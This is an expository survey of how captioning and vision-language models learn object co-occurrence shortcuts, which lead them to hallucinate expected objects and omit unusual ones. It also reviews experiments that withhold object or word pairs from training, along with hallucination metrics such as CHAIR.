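# Object co-occurrence shortcuts in image captioning and failures on unseen object combinations

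## Which objects appear together, and how a captioning model learns it

Image captioning is the automatic writing of a sentence that describes a picture. It can be used to tell people with impaired vision what a photograph contains, and general-purpose AI models that accept images now do it too. A captioning model learns from a large collection of pictures paired with descriptions. Some objects appear together in these pictures far more often than others, and the model can learn to rely on those pairings instead of the picture it is describing. Its captions then mention objects that are usual in a scene but missing from the photograph, and leave out objects that are present but unusual.

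*Let there be a clock on the beach* (Biten, Gomez and Karatzas, 2021) gives the example of a photograph of a man on a beach with a clock. One standard model of the time captioned it "A man on a beach with a surfboard", and another described the man as holding a frisbee. The photograph contains neither object, and neither caption mentions the clock. This kind of error is predictable because surfboards and frisbees are common in beach photographs and clocks are rare.

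### How a captioning model writes a sentence

In the standard design, a vision encoder turns the image into numerical features, and a language decoder writes the caption word by word from those features and the words so far. Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues (2014) built an early version in *Show and Tell*. Their encoder was a neural network that could already classify images, and their decoder was an LSTM, a network that carries a running memory from one word to the next. The decoder received the image once, before the first word. Feeding it in again at every step made the results worse, because the network fitted noise in the training images. By the end of a long caption, any image information the decoder retained had therefore passed through many updates of a memory that also tracked the sentence. Later designs gave the decoder access to regions of the image at every word.

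Write I for the image and y₁ to y_T for the words of the caption. The model computes

p(y | I) = p(y₁ | I) × p(y₂ | y₁, I) × … × p(y_T | y₁, …, y_{T−1}, I)

or, for short, the product over t of p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, I). Each factor is the probability of the next word, given the picture and everything written so far. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the captions that people wrote as probable as possible. In practice that means minimising a loss, the sum of −log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, I) over all the words, which charges the model more the less probability it gave to the word a person actually used. To caption a new picture, the decoder chooses a word, appends it and carries on until it reaches a stop symbol. It can draw each word at random from its distribution, always take the likeliest word, or keep several partial sentences in play at once, a method called beam search. Vinyals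 and colleagues kept 20.

That formula conditions each word's probability on both the image and the earlier words, and the loss is the same whichever of them the probability came from. After "a man on a beach with a", the word "surfboard" is likely whatever the image shows. Researchers call this expectation, based only on the preceding words, the language prior. Image features that register sand and sea also predict surfboards, so the model can use either the text or the image to lower its loss without locating a surfboard.

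### Vision-language models

Vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and produce text, now do most captioning. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical one, which consists of a vision encoder, a large language model of up to 235 billion parameters, and a small network that converts visual features into inputs for the language model.

The encoder is usually trained separately in the style of CLIP, which *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced. CLIP is a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text, trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Each training step compares all N × N possible pairings in a batch of N pairs. It raises the similarity of the N true pairings and lowers that of the other N² − N, as the book chapter *Machine Learning for Brain Disorders* (2023) explains. CLIP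 does not generate captions, but its features can also reflect which objects appear together.

Some developers have dropped parts of this recipe. In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) cite Kimi K3, whose developers trained the encoder from scratch along with the language model, and models with no encoder, which feed image patches straight into the language model. Brown and colleagues also trained all these designs themselves, and each learned images and language together under the same loss. That loss was cross-entropy on the text, which is the usual name for the 2014 loss, with no loss on the image inputs. In this stage, a picture affects the parameters only so far as it helps to predict words, though later stages, such as reinforcement learning, can add other goals.

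A large model can answer many questions about images without seeing them. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) attached a vision encoder to GLM-5.2, a language model with 743 billion parameters, and tested it on MMMU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions about images. It scored 56.8% with the images and 42.3% without them, where guessing gives 12.2%. Much of the score without images presumably comes from subject knowledge and clues in the answer options, so it doesn't measure learned object pairings. As an example of such a pairing, *HII-DPO* (2026) notes that a vision-language model may produce "sink" after "kitchen" because the two words appeared together in training.

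### Counting which objects go together

Much of the research on these errors uses COCO (Common Objects in Context), a dataset that labels the objects in each image separately from its captions. Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014), in *Microsoft COCO*, collected 328,000 photographs, mostly from the photo-sharing site Flickr. A search for "dog" tends to return large, centred dogs, so to find everyday scenes they searched for pairs such as "dog + car". The results usually contained several other kinds of object as well. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015), in *Microsoft COCO Captions*, then had crowd workers write five captions per image, which gave 413,915 captions for the 82,783 training images. Captioning research uses 80 object categories, which form 3,160 possible pairs. The pairings in COCO reflect the search terms as well as how objects occur together in the world, and they are limited to scenes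 that people had photographed.

VLMs learn from much larger collections, and people did not write all of the captions. Qwen3-VL's training data includes web captions that an earlier model rewrote in more detail. If that earlier model tended to mention expected objects, the tendency could carry over into the new training data.

Co-occurrence means two objects appearing in the same image or caption, and the simplest way to measure it is to count. In an invented training set of 10,000 images, a dog appears in 500, a couch in 400 and a skateboard in 300. A dog and a couch appear together in 120 images, and a dog and a skateboard in 3. If the objects appeared independently, we would expect 10,000 × 0.05 × 0.04 = 20 images with both a dog and a couch, and 15 with both a dog and a skateboard.

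Pointwise mutual information (PMI) puts the comparison on a logarithmic scale:

PMI(a, b) = log₂ [ P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

It is zero when two objects are independent, positive when they appear together more often than expected by chance, and negative when they appear together less often. Couches appear with dogs six times as often as expected by chance, while skateboards appear with dogs only a fifth as often as expected.

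| | Couch | Skateboard |
|---|---|---|
| Images containing the object | 400 | 300 |
| Images containing it and a dog | 120 | 3 |
| Joint images expected under independence | 20 | 15 |
| Probability of the object, given a dog | 24% | 0.6% |
| PMI with dog | +2.6 bits | −2.3 bits |

PMI is also the amount by which the training loss on an object's word falls when a model takes the first object into account. Suppose, for simplicity, that captions name the second object exactly as often as it appears. A model fitted only to how common couches are gives "couch" a probability of 4%, so its loss is log₂(1/0.04), about 4.6 bits, whenever the word comes up. A model that has learned which objects appear with dogs gives "couch" a probability of 24% after "dog", and its loss is about 2.1 bits. The difference, about 2.6 bits before rounding, is the PMI. On "skateboard", the second model's loss is 2.3 bits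 higher than the first's, but only 3 of the dog images contain skateboards, while 120 contain couches. Over all the dog images, its loss is therefore about 310 bits lower on couches and about 7 bits higher on skateboards, so maximising the likelihood of captions rewards learning which objects go together.

### When context should win

Context is still useful. Lin and colleagues observe that many objects in photographs are so small or ambiguous that they are recognizable only from context.

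Take a blurred picture of a dog on something low and flat, which is either a couch or a skateboard. Say the visual evidence favours skateboard by 10 to 1, meaning that a skateboard would produce those pixels ten times as readily as a couch would. The prior odds come from the counts: given a dog, couch beats skateboard by 120 to 3, or 40 to 1. Bayes' rule multiplies the two:

odds of couch over skateboard = (1/10) × 40 = 4 to 1

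So "couch" is the right answer, even though the pixel evidence favors "skateboard". Without the dog, the prior odds would have been close to even, because the images without dogs contain 280 couches and 297 skateboards. "Skateboard" would then have been the more likely answer, by about 10.6 to 1.

For blurred pictures like this one, from the same source as the training set, "couch" will be right four times in five. A decoder that always picks the most likely word will write "couch" every time, so even if the model estimates the probabilities correctly, all of its mistakes will be on the less common pictures, those of a dog on a skateboard.

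The reasoning can also go wrong in two ways. First, the model can give the prior too much weight. If the photograph is sharp and favours skateboard by 1,000 to 1, Bayes' rule gives skateboard by 25 to 1, but such a model still outputs "couch". Second, the prior from training may not fit the test images. Suppose the picture is as blurred as before, but the test images show dogs on skateboards as often as dogs on couches. The prior odds are then even, so skateboard is the answer at 10 to 1. A model that still uses the 40 to 1 prior odds from training will answer "couch" and be wrong ten times in eleven.

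Experiments do not always separate these two failures. A test set full of rare pairs has a different prior from the training data, so a model can do badly on it even after making the best possible use of that data. An experiment can show that a model neglects the image only if the pictures are clear.

### What makes it a shortcut

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. An overfitted rule fits the training data but fails on new examples of the same kind. A shortcut also works on those new examples, but fails when the test data differ systematically from the training data, where the intended rule still works.

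In one toy example, a network is trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left and the moons are in the other two corners, so the network learns to classify by position. It does very well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy falls to chance when the shapes move. Similar but less clear-cut failures occur with photographs. Image classifiers have failed to recognise a cow on a beach and have labelled an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep.

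In captioning, a shortcut is a rule that works on the training distribution but fails when a regularity it relies on no longer holds. One example is "There is a dog, so the thing underneath is a couch." Splitting a dataset at random into training and test images leaves the object pairings nearly the same in both, so a model can score well on the test images whether it recognises couches or follows this rule.

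Limited training data and the cross-entropy loss may help explain why a network relies on the co-occurrence rule even when the pixels are clear. With unlimited data, a model that maximised likelihood perfectly would weigh the pixels against the prior as Bayes' rule does. In practice, Geirhos and colleagues point out, a classifier trained with cross-entropy tends to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. In the invented training set, 123 images contain a dog with either a couch or a skateboard, and "couch" is right for 120 of them, which leaves only three images from which the model can learn the difference.

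More data of the same kind may not help, since Geirhos and colleagues find that even very large datasets contain opportunities for shortcuts. People also use context and react faster to objects in their expected surroundings, but missing context harms their answers much less than a network's.

### Hallucination and omission

Relying on this shortcut produces two kinds of error. One is object hallucination, in which the caption names an object that is not in the image. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues study this error in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018). The other is omission, in which the caption leaves out a visible object that the test requires it to mention.

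A caption can hallucinate some objects and omit others, as with the surfboard and the clock. *Neural Baby Talk* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) gives another example, a picture of a puppy at a table with a cake. A captioning model of the period produced "A dog is sitting on a couch with a toy." It hallucinated the couch and the toy and omitted the table and the cake. Object detectors of the time could find both the table and the cake in that photograph, so it is hard to blame the errors on a poor picture.

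Omitting an object is harder to score as an error than naming one that is absent. Chen and colleagues told their crowd workers to describe the important parts of a scene and leave out unimportant details, so a caption that omits an object isn't necessarily wrong. They also estimated, for each word, how likely a person is to use it when the thing it describes is present. That probability is high for "elephant" and low for an adjective like "bright". Tests of omission are more reliable for elephants than for a spoon at the edge of a table. Chen and colleagues assumed that people never name an absent object, but captioning models do.

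### New combinations and new objects

An unseen combination is a set of objects that each appear in training but never together. Lu and colleagues describe a model that has to caption an image of a dog at a table after training on images of dogs on couches and people at tables.

This is a different problem from describing novel objects, which no training caption mentions. *Deep Compositional Captioning* (Hendricks, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2015) removed from COCO's training data every image-caption pair that described any of eight objects, including zebras, buses and pizzas. Its model had to learn those objects from labelled images without captions and from text without images, then use them in sentences by analogy. It could describe an alpaca, for instance, by reusing what it had learned about the word "sheep". *nocaps* (Agrawal, Desai and colleagues, 2018) extended the task to nearly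 400 kinds of object that COCO's captions mention rarely or never. Some nocaps images contain only novel objects and others mix them with familiar ones, so a failure may come from not knowing a word, from an unfamiliar pairing, or from both.

Novel objects and unseen combinations differ in their training counts. A novel object has a count of zero, so its PMI with any other object is undefined (zero divided by zero). In an unseen combination, each object appears in many training images but the two never appear together, so their PMI is minus infinity. The model can still learn both words and what both objects look like. In the example, deleting the three images of dogs with skateboards would leave 497 images of dogs and 297 of skateboards. Researchers do this deliberately in a held-out split, which excludes chosen pairs from training and reserves them for testing.

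## Testing captioning models on object pairs withheld from training

Between 2016 and 2019, three groups re-divided COCO so that chosen combinations appeared only in the test images. Captioning models of the time described those combinations badly, and each group proposed a model that did somewhat better. How much of the failure came from the gap in the training data is less clear. A model may leave a pair out of its caption because the two things never appeared together in training, because one of them is small, or because few people would mention it. Separating these explanations requires a second model whose training data included the pair, and only the 2019 experiment had one.

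### Subject, relation and object

An ordinary test set shows whether a model can describe new photographs of familiar scenes. In *Learning to generalize to new compositions in image understanding*, Atzmon, Berant and colleagues (2016) wanted to measure separately how well it handles new combinations of familiar things. They used a parser and hand-written patterns to reduce COCO captions to subject-relation-object triplets, such as "man, ride, horse". They kept only the 14,577 images in which an existing object detector had found both the subject and the object.

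They then randomly assigned about four fifths of the triplets to training and the rest to testing, so no triplet appeared in both. If a noun appeared only in the test set, they moved all its triplets to training. For comparison, they also used COCO's standard split, in which the same triplet can appear in both training and test images.

The captioning model was Show, Attend and Tell, a 2015 design whose LSTM decoder weights different parts of the image before each word. Atzmon and colleagues retrained the decoder to produce triplets instead of sentences. They compared it with a much simpler structured model, which gives every candidate triplet a score:

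score = a × Subject(s) + b × Object(o) + c × Relation(r) + d × Pair₁(s, r) + e × Pair₂(r, o)

Here s, r and o are the subject, relation and object. The first two terms measure how strongly the detector's labels for two boxes support the subject and the object. The score for "cow", for instance, combines the detector's scores for "ox", "bull" and "calf". The relation term comes from a classifier that predicts the relation from the two boxes. The two pair terms are how often the subject occurs with the relation, and the relation with the object, in the training data. Training sets the five weights, a to e, so that correct triplets score higher than wrong ones.

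No term in the sum requires the full triplet to have appeared in training. Suppose the training set has dogs riding in cars and men riding surfboards, but no dog riding a surfboard. The model can still give "dog, ride, surfboard" a high score by combining the evidence for a dog and a surfboard with the counts for "dog, ride" and "ride, surfboard". An LSTM, by contrast, predicts each word from all the earlier ones, so it can memorise whole triplets.

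On the standard division, the two models were close. The top-ranked triplet matched one from the image's own captions 10.6% of the time for the structured model and 9.4% for Show, Attend and Tell. On withheld triplets, the structured model fell to 6.0% and Show, Attend and Tell to 0.85%. Show, Attend and Tell generalised far worse even though it had fitted that division's training images better, scoring 15% on them against 8.3% for the structured model. Atzmon and colleagues tried many sizes of word vector and LSTM memory, but none closed the gap.

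All these percentages are low partly because a triplet counted as correct only if it exactly matched the words of a human caption. When Atzmon and colleagues checked 100 of the structured model's predictions by hand, they found that 32 described something in the image.

The split withheld triplets, which is a weaker condition than withholding object pairs. "Man, ride, horse" could be in the test set while "man, hold, horse" was in training, so the models may have seen many men with horses. The dataset also favored the structured model, which relies on a detector, because it contained only images where the detector had succeeded. This can't fully explain the model's lead on withheld triplets, because the same advantage applied on the standard split, where the two models scored nearly the same. When Atzmon and colleagues removed all image evidence about the relation, the structured model still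 scored 4.8% on withheld triplets, more than five times as much as Show, Attend and Tell. Most of its lead seems to have come from recognizing the two objects in their boxes.

### Robust-COCO and slot filling

Lu and colleagues, whose puppy and cake appeared earlier, withheld pairs of objects. They pooled COCO's training and validation images and divided them again to make a split called robust-COCO, as follows:

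1. For each image, list which of the 80 object categories its captions mention.
2. Count how often each pair of categories occurs together in these lists.
3. Starting with the least frequent pair, assign pairs to the test set one after another, while keeping at least half of each category's instances in training.
4. Put the remaining images in the training set.

This gave 110,234 images for training, 3,915 for validation and 9,138 for testing. In the invented dataset of 10,000 images, the three photographs of a dog with a skateboard would be among the first to move. The pairs that Lu and colleagues actually withheld include dog and skateboard, cat and remote control, and bird and orange.

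The counts come from captions, so a training photograph could still show a remote control beside a cat if no caption mentioned both. The split therefore withholds the word pair from the decoder more reliably than it withholds the object pair from the image features.

The model that Lu and colleagues proposed, Neural Baby Talk, first writes a sentence with gaps in it. For the puppy photograph, this would be "A ___ is sitting at a ___ with a ___", and each gap belongs to a box that an object detector has drawn on the image. Before each word, the decoder computes a probability for every detected region, plus one for an extra option that stands for an ordinary word. If it chooses the extra option, it takes a word such as "sitting" from its vocabulary. If it chooses a region, it leaves a gap there. In symbols, the probability of a word that names an object is

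p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, I) = p(yₜ | rₜ, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, I) × p(rₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, I)

where rₜ is the region. A second stage fills the gaps. The detector supplies a category such as "dog", one small network chooses between singular and plural, and another chooses a more specific word such as "puppy".

If the detector finds a table and no couch, no gap can become "couch", however often dogs appear on couches in the captions. But the decoder can still name an object without pointing to a region, because it learns "cat" as an ordinary word whenever the detector misses the cat in a training image. The probability of choosing a region also depends on the words so far, so the decoder can skip an object that is unlikely to follow them. In one example from Lu and colleagues, the model captioned a picture of a bird and an orange as "A bird sitting on a branch in a tree."

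Lu and colleagues counted a caption as accurate if it named both objects of a withheld pair that also appeared in at least one of the image's human captions. They compared their model, Neural Baby Talk, with Up-Down, a leading captioner whose decoder weights the features of detected regions before generating each word. Up-Down named the pair in 39.7% of test images and Neural Baby Talk in 42.4%. Neural Baby Talk reached 45.7% when it used the true object boxes and categories instead of the detector's output.

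The run with true boxes is the most informative of the three. Perfect detection added only 3.3 points, and more than half of the captions still left out at least one of the two objects. Those omissions came from the choice of what to mention. A detector trained on COCO's original training images would have seen some of robust-COCO's test photographs, so detection could have been slightly better than on entirely new pictures.

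The accuracy measure does not detect hallucination. A caption that names the dog and the skateboard but adds an absent frisbee still counts as accurate. Rohrbach and colleagues measured hallucination on this split separately. Standard caption scores do not make up for this limitation. Lu and colleagues found that these scores were generally two to three points lower on robust-COCO than on the usual test set. The exception was CIDEr, which measures how much a caption's wording overlaps with captions written by people and gives more weight to rarer phrases. CIDEr fell by about 13 points for both models, from 105.4 to 92.0 for Up-Down and from 107.2 to 94.1 for Neural Baby Talk. Some of that drop may be unrelated to the withheld pairs, because the two test sets contain different photographs.

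The captioner in *Neural Twins Talk* (2020) beat earlier results on robust-COCO in three of five metrics. Its largest CIDEr gain came on the usual COCO split, which has more training data.

### Withholding adjectives and verbs

*Compositional Generalization in Image Captioning* (Nikolaus, Abdou and colleagues, 2019) withheld 24 pairs of a noun with an adjective or verb, such as "black cat", "small plane" and "man eating". Although these are not pairs of objects, the experiment is relevant to object pairs because it leaves the same kind of gap in the training data and has much better controls.

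Nikolaus and colleagues chose common pairs, with more than 100 examples each in COCO's validation images. The rarest, "big cat", appears in the captions of 184 training images, and the most frequent, "hold child", in those of 1,328. They made four versions of the training set, each without six of the pairs, which never removed more than 5% of the images. A model trained without "black cat" could still learn "black" from images of dogs and "cat" from images of tabbies. They tested the models on validation images in which at least one of the five human captions contained the withheld pair.

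On average, only 1.57 of the five human captions for a test image used the pair, so a model that omitted it from a single caption would not necessarily be at fault. Nikolaus and colleagues therefore had each model generate five captions per image and counted a success if at least one contained the pair, a measure called Recall@5. They accepted synonyms and used a parser to check that the adjective or verb belonged to the noun.

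Show, Attend and Tell scored 3.0 and Up-Down scored 6.5 when the pairs were withheld from training. An Up-Down model trained on all of COCO, including the pairs, scored 33.3 on the same test images. That model had more training data, but a difference of less than 5% can hardly explain a fivefold gap, so most of the loss must come from the missing combinations.

The seen-pair score of 33.3 also shows that a low score can be misleading without a comparison. Even a model trained on hundreds of examples of the pair failed to produce it for two thirds of the images. Much of this failure depended on how noticeable the pair was. When Nikolaus and colleagues restricted the test to images where all five people had mentioned the pair in their captions, the same model's recall rose to 75.2.

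The models trained without the pairs usually named the objects correctly, but they dropped the adjective or chose another, writing "white and green airplane" for a small plane. They also replaced verbs with vaguer ones, describing a man as "sitting with a plate of food" instead of eating. Such captions are still true, so these failures are closer to omitting a detail than to adding a false one, like the surfboard on the beach.

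Some of the seen-pair model's success may have come from a shortcut. It produced "big plane" for 58.3% of the relevant images, while Up-Down trained without the pair never did. Size words in COCO have almost no connection with how large an object looks. Planes that people called small filled about 33,700 pixels on average, and planes that people called big filled about 33,300. Nikolaus and colleagues suspect that the model had learned which nouns people often call big. If so, withholding the pair removed a co-occurrence rule from a model that had little ability to judge size in the first place.

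Eight of the 24 pairs involve size, but the main result still holds without them. The remaining pairs involve colours and actions, which are easier to see, and the gap is just as wide, with averages of about 9.6 when the pairs are withheld from training and 40.1 when they are included.

### Is caption generation the weak part?

To find out where the failure arose, Nikolaus and colleagues tested a model that matches images with captions but does not generate them. For each image, the model ranked the five correct captions among captions from 1,000 other images. The wrong captions contained only one half of the pair. The score again measured whether the pair appeared in the top five captions. The model scored 46.3 with the pairs withheld from training and 47.0 with them included, so withholding them made almost no difference.

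They concluded that the weak part is caption generation, which relies too heavily on word sequences from the training captions. But the matching test is easier in one respect. If the correct caption is "a black cat on a laptop", the model can find it from the laptop alone, even if it cannot connect "black" with "cat". The figures of 46.3 and 47.0 may be close partly because the task rarely depends on the withheld pair.

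Better evidence comes from the captioning model that they built next. It has two LSTM layers. The lower one reads the words so far, and the upper one combines its output with image features to choose the next word. The lower layer also turns a complete caption into a vector, which the model compares with a vector for the image. The captioning part trains on the usual cross-entropy loss, and the matching part on

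L_rank = max over s′ of [α + cos(i, s′) − cos(i, s)]₊ + max over i′ of [α + cos(i′, s) − cos(i, s)]₊

where i is an image, s its correct caption, s′ a wrong caption, i′ a wrong image, and [x]₊ means x or zero, whichever is larger. Cosine similarity, cos, is high when two vectors point the same way. The loss is zero only when the correct match beats the closest wrong caption and the closest wrong image by a margin α. A stock sentence that fits hundreds of beach photographs has a hard time here, because the second term compares the same sentence across different images. Cross-entropy rewards high probability on common word sequences, while this loss gives no credit to a caption for being common.

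To caption an image, the model generates 100 candidates by beam search and then re-ranks them by their similarity to the image. Training on both tasks did not improve recall by itself, which stayed at 6.5 without re-ranking but rose to 13.2 with it. For many of these images, the decoder had therefore produced the right combination among its 100 candidates but assigned it too low a probability to reach the top five. This failure lies in generation, because the same network had the information needed to rank the better caption higher.

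Re-ranking helped most where the visual evidence was clear. Recall for "red bus" rose from 29.7 to 48.7, compared with 65.5 for the Up-Down model trained on the pair, while recall for "small plane" stayed at zero. Overall, re-ranking closed about a quarter of the gap between recall without training on the pairs (6.5) and recall with it (33.3). Nikolaus and colleagues did not apply re-ranking to a model that had seen the pairs, so the real gap could be larger.

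The re-ranked captions did worse on some standard scores, with CIDEr falling from 98.1 for Up-Down to 92.7. They were also more varied, with 93.6% being new sentences, compared with 56.4% for Up-Down. CIDEr gives higher scores to wording that people have used for the same image. A researcher choosing between these models by CIDEr would have picked the one that combined concepts less well.

### What each split can establish

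The scores in the table below are not comparable across columns because each experiment measured something different. For example, Up-Down's 39.7% on robust-COCO can't be compared directly with its 6.5 on adjectives and verbs, because captions normally name the main objects, while adjectives are optional.

| | Triplets (2016) | Robust-COCO (2018) | Adjectives and verbs (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What training lacks | A subject, relation and object together | Two object categories together in an image's captions | A noun with a particular adjective or verb |
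| Choice of combinations | Random | Least frequent first | Common pairs |
| What counts as success | The top triplet matches a human one | One caption names both objects | One of five captions contains the pair |
| Standard captioner | 0.85% | 39.7% | 6.5% |
| Proposed model | 6.0% | 42.4% | 13.2% |
| Standard captioner that saw the combinations, on the same images | Not measured | Not measured | 33.3% |

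The last row matters most for robust-COCO. Lu and colleagues chose the pairs that captions mention together least often. Some of these pairs are rare because the objects seldom appear together, but others may be rare because one object is usually too small or dull to mention, like an orange in a tree. A test image qualifies even if only one of its human captions names both objects, so it is unclear how many of the 60% of captions that missed the pair would have included it after ordinary training. In the 2019 experiment, a model that had seen the pairs still missed most of them, so many of these captions might have missed the pair anyway.

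To settle this, researchers could put some images of each withheld pair back into training, remove the same number of other images, train the same model again, and caption the same test photographs. The difference in accuracy between the two runs would show how much the model loses by never having seen the pair. The rarest pairs may have too few photographs for this test, which is one practical reason to withhold common pairs, as Nikolaus and colleagues did.

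Comparing scores on different sets of images is a poor way to measure the effect of withholding pairs. In *Combine to Describe*, Pantazopoulos, Suglia and Eshghi (2022) took six of the 24 pairs and compared test images that contained a withheld pair with an equal number that did not. CIDEr was 105.9 on the images with withheld pairs and 116.0 on those without, and they attributed the difference to the model's inability to combine concepts. But the other five scores they reported were slightly higher on the images with withheld pairs. The two sets of images differ in content, which seems enough to explain the conflicting results.

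### Newer decoders on the same pairs

In the same experiment, Pantazopoulos and colleagues trained a Transformer, the kind of network that has since replaced LSTMs in most language models. After ordinary training, its Recall@5 on the six pairs was 11.8. They then used a common second stage of training, which rewards the model for captions with high CIDEr scores. CIDEr on the test images rose from 105.9 to 116.1, but Recall@5 on the six pairs fell to 7.45.

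They attribute the fall to the reward. If most human captions of an image do not mention that the cat is black, a model that mentions it loses points even though it is right, so it learns to leave such details out. An attempt to improve captions can therefore strengthen the preference for expected wording, while the usual scores show only the improvement.

In *The Role of Syntactic Planning in Compositional Image Captioning*, Bugliarello and Elliott (2021) tried to reduce the decoder's reliance on familiar word sequences by having it write a part-of-speech tag before each word. After writing the tag "adjective", the word "white" and the tag "noun", the decoder need only choose among nouns, so it may give "dog" a fair probability even if "white dog" never appeared in its training captions. Across all 24 pairs, the tags raised Recall@5 from 9.2 to 11.1 for Up-Down, from 13.5 to 15.4 for a re-ranking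 model, and from 10.1 to 12.1 for a Transformer.

The gains are small but consistent. In a trial on the validation images, a meaningless tag also raised Up-Down's score slightly, from 9.5 to 10.5, apparently because it breaks up familiar two-word sequences. The Transformer scored far higher than Up-Down on CIDEr, the usual measure of caption quality (115.7 against 94.4), but its recall on new combinations was less than one point higher.

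Bugliarello and Elliott also gave Up-Down the same wide beam as the re-ranking model, which raised Up-Down's score, particularly for verbs. Re-ranking improved on this stronger baseline by about 4 points, compared with nearly 7 in the original re-ranking experiment.

### Why pretraining makes such splits unreliable

All these experiments depend on knowing what text the decoder had learned from. Nikolaus and colleagues trained their word vectors from scratch because vectors learned from large text collections could already have linked "black" with "cat". None of the experiments controlled the image training data as strictly. For instance, Bugliarello and Elliott took their image features from a detector trained on Visual Genome, another collection of labelled photographs, which could well include black cats.

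A modern VLM has neither restriction. Its language model was trained on a large part of the web, and its vision encoder on hundreds of millions of images or more. Removing every black cat from a captioning dataset does not undo that training. To withhold the combination completely, a researcher would have to search all the training text and images for it, then repeat the pretraining without the matches. Outside researchers cannot do this for most models. Park, Cai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations* that the training data is often proprietary, and that even the test questions of well-known benchmarks may have leaked into it.

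A pair missing from COCO may not be rare in other datasets. *Stranger Things* (2026) uses a normalised form of PMI to sort each object's companions into typical and atypical ones. It does this for the same 80 categories with counts from COCO and again with counts from Objects365, which has 1.7 million training images. The overlap between the two resulting lists, measured as the number of shared companions divided by the number of distinct companions across both, averaged 0.64 for typical companions but only 0.44 for atypical ones.

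Failure on a withheld combination can be informative even if the model may have seen that combination before. *Sequential Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2024) makes this argument about its tests of pretrained models. The researchers could not rule out earlier exposure to the test combinations, but the models did much worse on them than on a random split of the same data, and earlier exposure should only have helped. Success is harder to interpret, because a model that correctly describes a dog on a skateboard may have combined two familiar concepts or may have been trained on many such pictures.

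In *COVR*, Bogin, Gupta and colleagues (2021) tested pretrained models on questions about sets of real photographs, after withholding some types of reasoning from the training questions. One split, for example, included questions with "all" and questions with "and" in training, but kept questions with both for the test. The models generalised poorly in 10 of 21 set-ups, and the researchers found no simple rule for which ones. The splits concern the structure of questions, so the results show only that pretraining does not automatically solve the general problem of unseen combinations.

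Researchers who want to test object pairs that are truly absent from the training data can now use a model whose training data is public and search that data, as *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) does for CLIP. They can also train small models from scratch on artificial scenes, or invent concepts that no earlier data could contain.

### Withheld combinations since 2025

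Recent experiments have used all of these approaches, mostly on tasks other than captioning. Several include the comparison with seen pairs that robust-COCO lacks, and their results are mixed.

*Better Retrieval, Not Better Binding* (2026) reports the clearest penalty for new combinations. It tests how well a model finds a first-person video from a description of an action. Average precision was 24.30 for verb-noun combinations that occurred in the model's pretraining data and 14.92 for new combinations of familiar words, no better than the 14.98 for actions in which a word was unfamiliar. These groups contain different actions, so some of the gap may come from the new ones being harder to recognise. Among combinations in the pretraining data, how often they occurred explained very little of the variation in the opposite task, finding the description for a video.

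*From Sound to Sense* (2026) found that a model that locates objects in aerial images from spoken requests did no worse on withheld combinations of attribute and object than on familiar ones. In the standard test set for this task, 277 of the 278 combinations also occur in training, so a good score there is almost no evidence of how a model handles new ones. The researchers therefore built a new split and retrained the model on, for example, blue ships and red cars but not blue cars. However, they stopped training early, when the model scored 49.10 on the standard validation set, compared with 64.32 for a fully trained one. Shortcuts may become stronger with more training, so the researchers regard the question as open.

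The variety of the training data may account for some of these differences. *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (2026) tested models on questions about artificial scenes, with 20% of the possible combinations of object properties withheld from training. The researchers planned training sets that covered 80%, 40% and 20% of all combinations. In one of their three types of scene, even 20% was enough for models to handle new combinations as well as familiar ones, so the researchers reduced coverage to between 10% and 1% to make the test difficult. They suspect that many of the properties in those scenes did not matter for the questions. Likewise, a captioning model may be better at describing a dog beside a new object if its training images showed dogs with dozens of different objects rather than almost always on couches.

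Liu and Cao (2025), in *Independent Density Estimation for Compositional Generalization*, also treat each word separately, as the structured model of 2016 did. They link individual words to their own image features, then combine the predictions, and they report better results than existing models on unseen combinations. *Quantum Models with Multi-Stage Training for Compositional Concept Generalization* (2026) tests a similar skill on pictures of simple shapes. The model must match an image to a caption such as "cone left cube" without having trained on that arrangement.

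The experiment closest to captioning is in *Modal Aphasia* (2025), which studies models that can both draw and describe images. The researchers gave made-up names to visual concepts, trained the models on 80% of the possible combinations, and tested them on the rest. The models drew the unseen combinations accurately but described the same concepts poorly, and for some concepts did no better than chance. Since the models could draw the unseen combinations, the absence of those combinations from training probably doesn't explain the poor descriptions, though a test of descriptions alone might have suggested that it did.

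## Naming objects that are absent but usually present

The tests of withheld pairs did not penalise captions for naming absent objects. In 2018, Rohrbach and colleagues introduced CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), a metric that counts these errors. Researchers now also use it on vision-language models. A later test, POPE, asks yes-or-no questions about absent objects. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), a survey of vision-language models, notes that no single metric has become standard and that researchers commonly report both CHAIR and POPE.

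### Scoring a caption

CHAIR has two versions, one for objects and one for captions:

CHAIRi = absent objects named / all objects named

CHAIRs = captions that name at least one absent object / all captions

Neural Baby Talk, the slot-filling captioner, described one photograph as "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench." The photograph has no bench. Scoring the caption takes three steps:

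1. Match the words to COCO's 80 categories with a list of synonyms. "Woman" becomes "person", and "cell phone" and "bench" are categories already. Two-word names need care, so that a "hot dog" does not count as a dog.
2. List what is in the image. The list combines the objects that COCO's annotators labelled with those that the five human captions mention.
3. Compare the two. The person and the phone are on the list and the bench is not, so CHAIRi is 1/3. CHAIRs, for this one caption, is 1.

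Another captioner wrote "A woman is talking on a cell phone", which scores zero on both. CIDEr scored this correct caption lower (0.54) than the one that mentions the bench (0.87).

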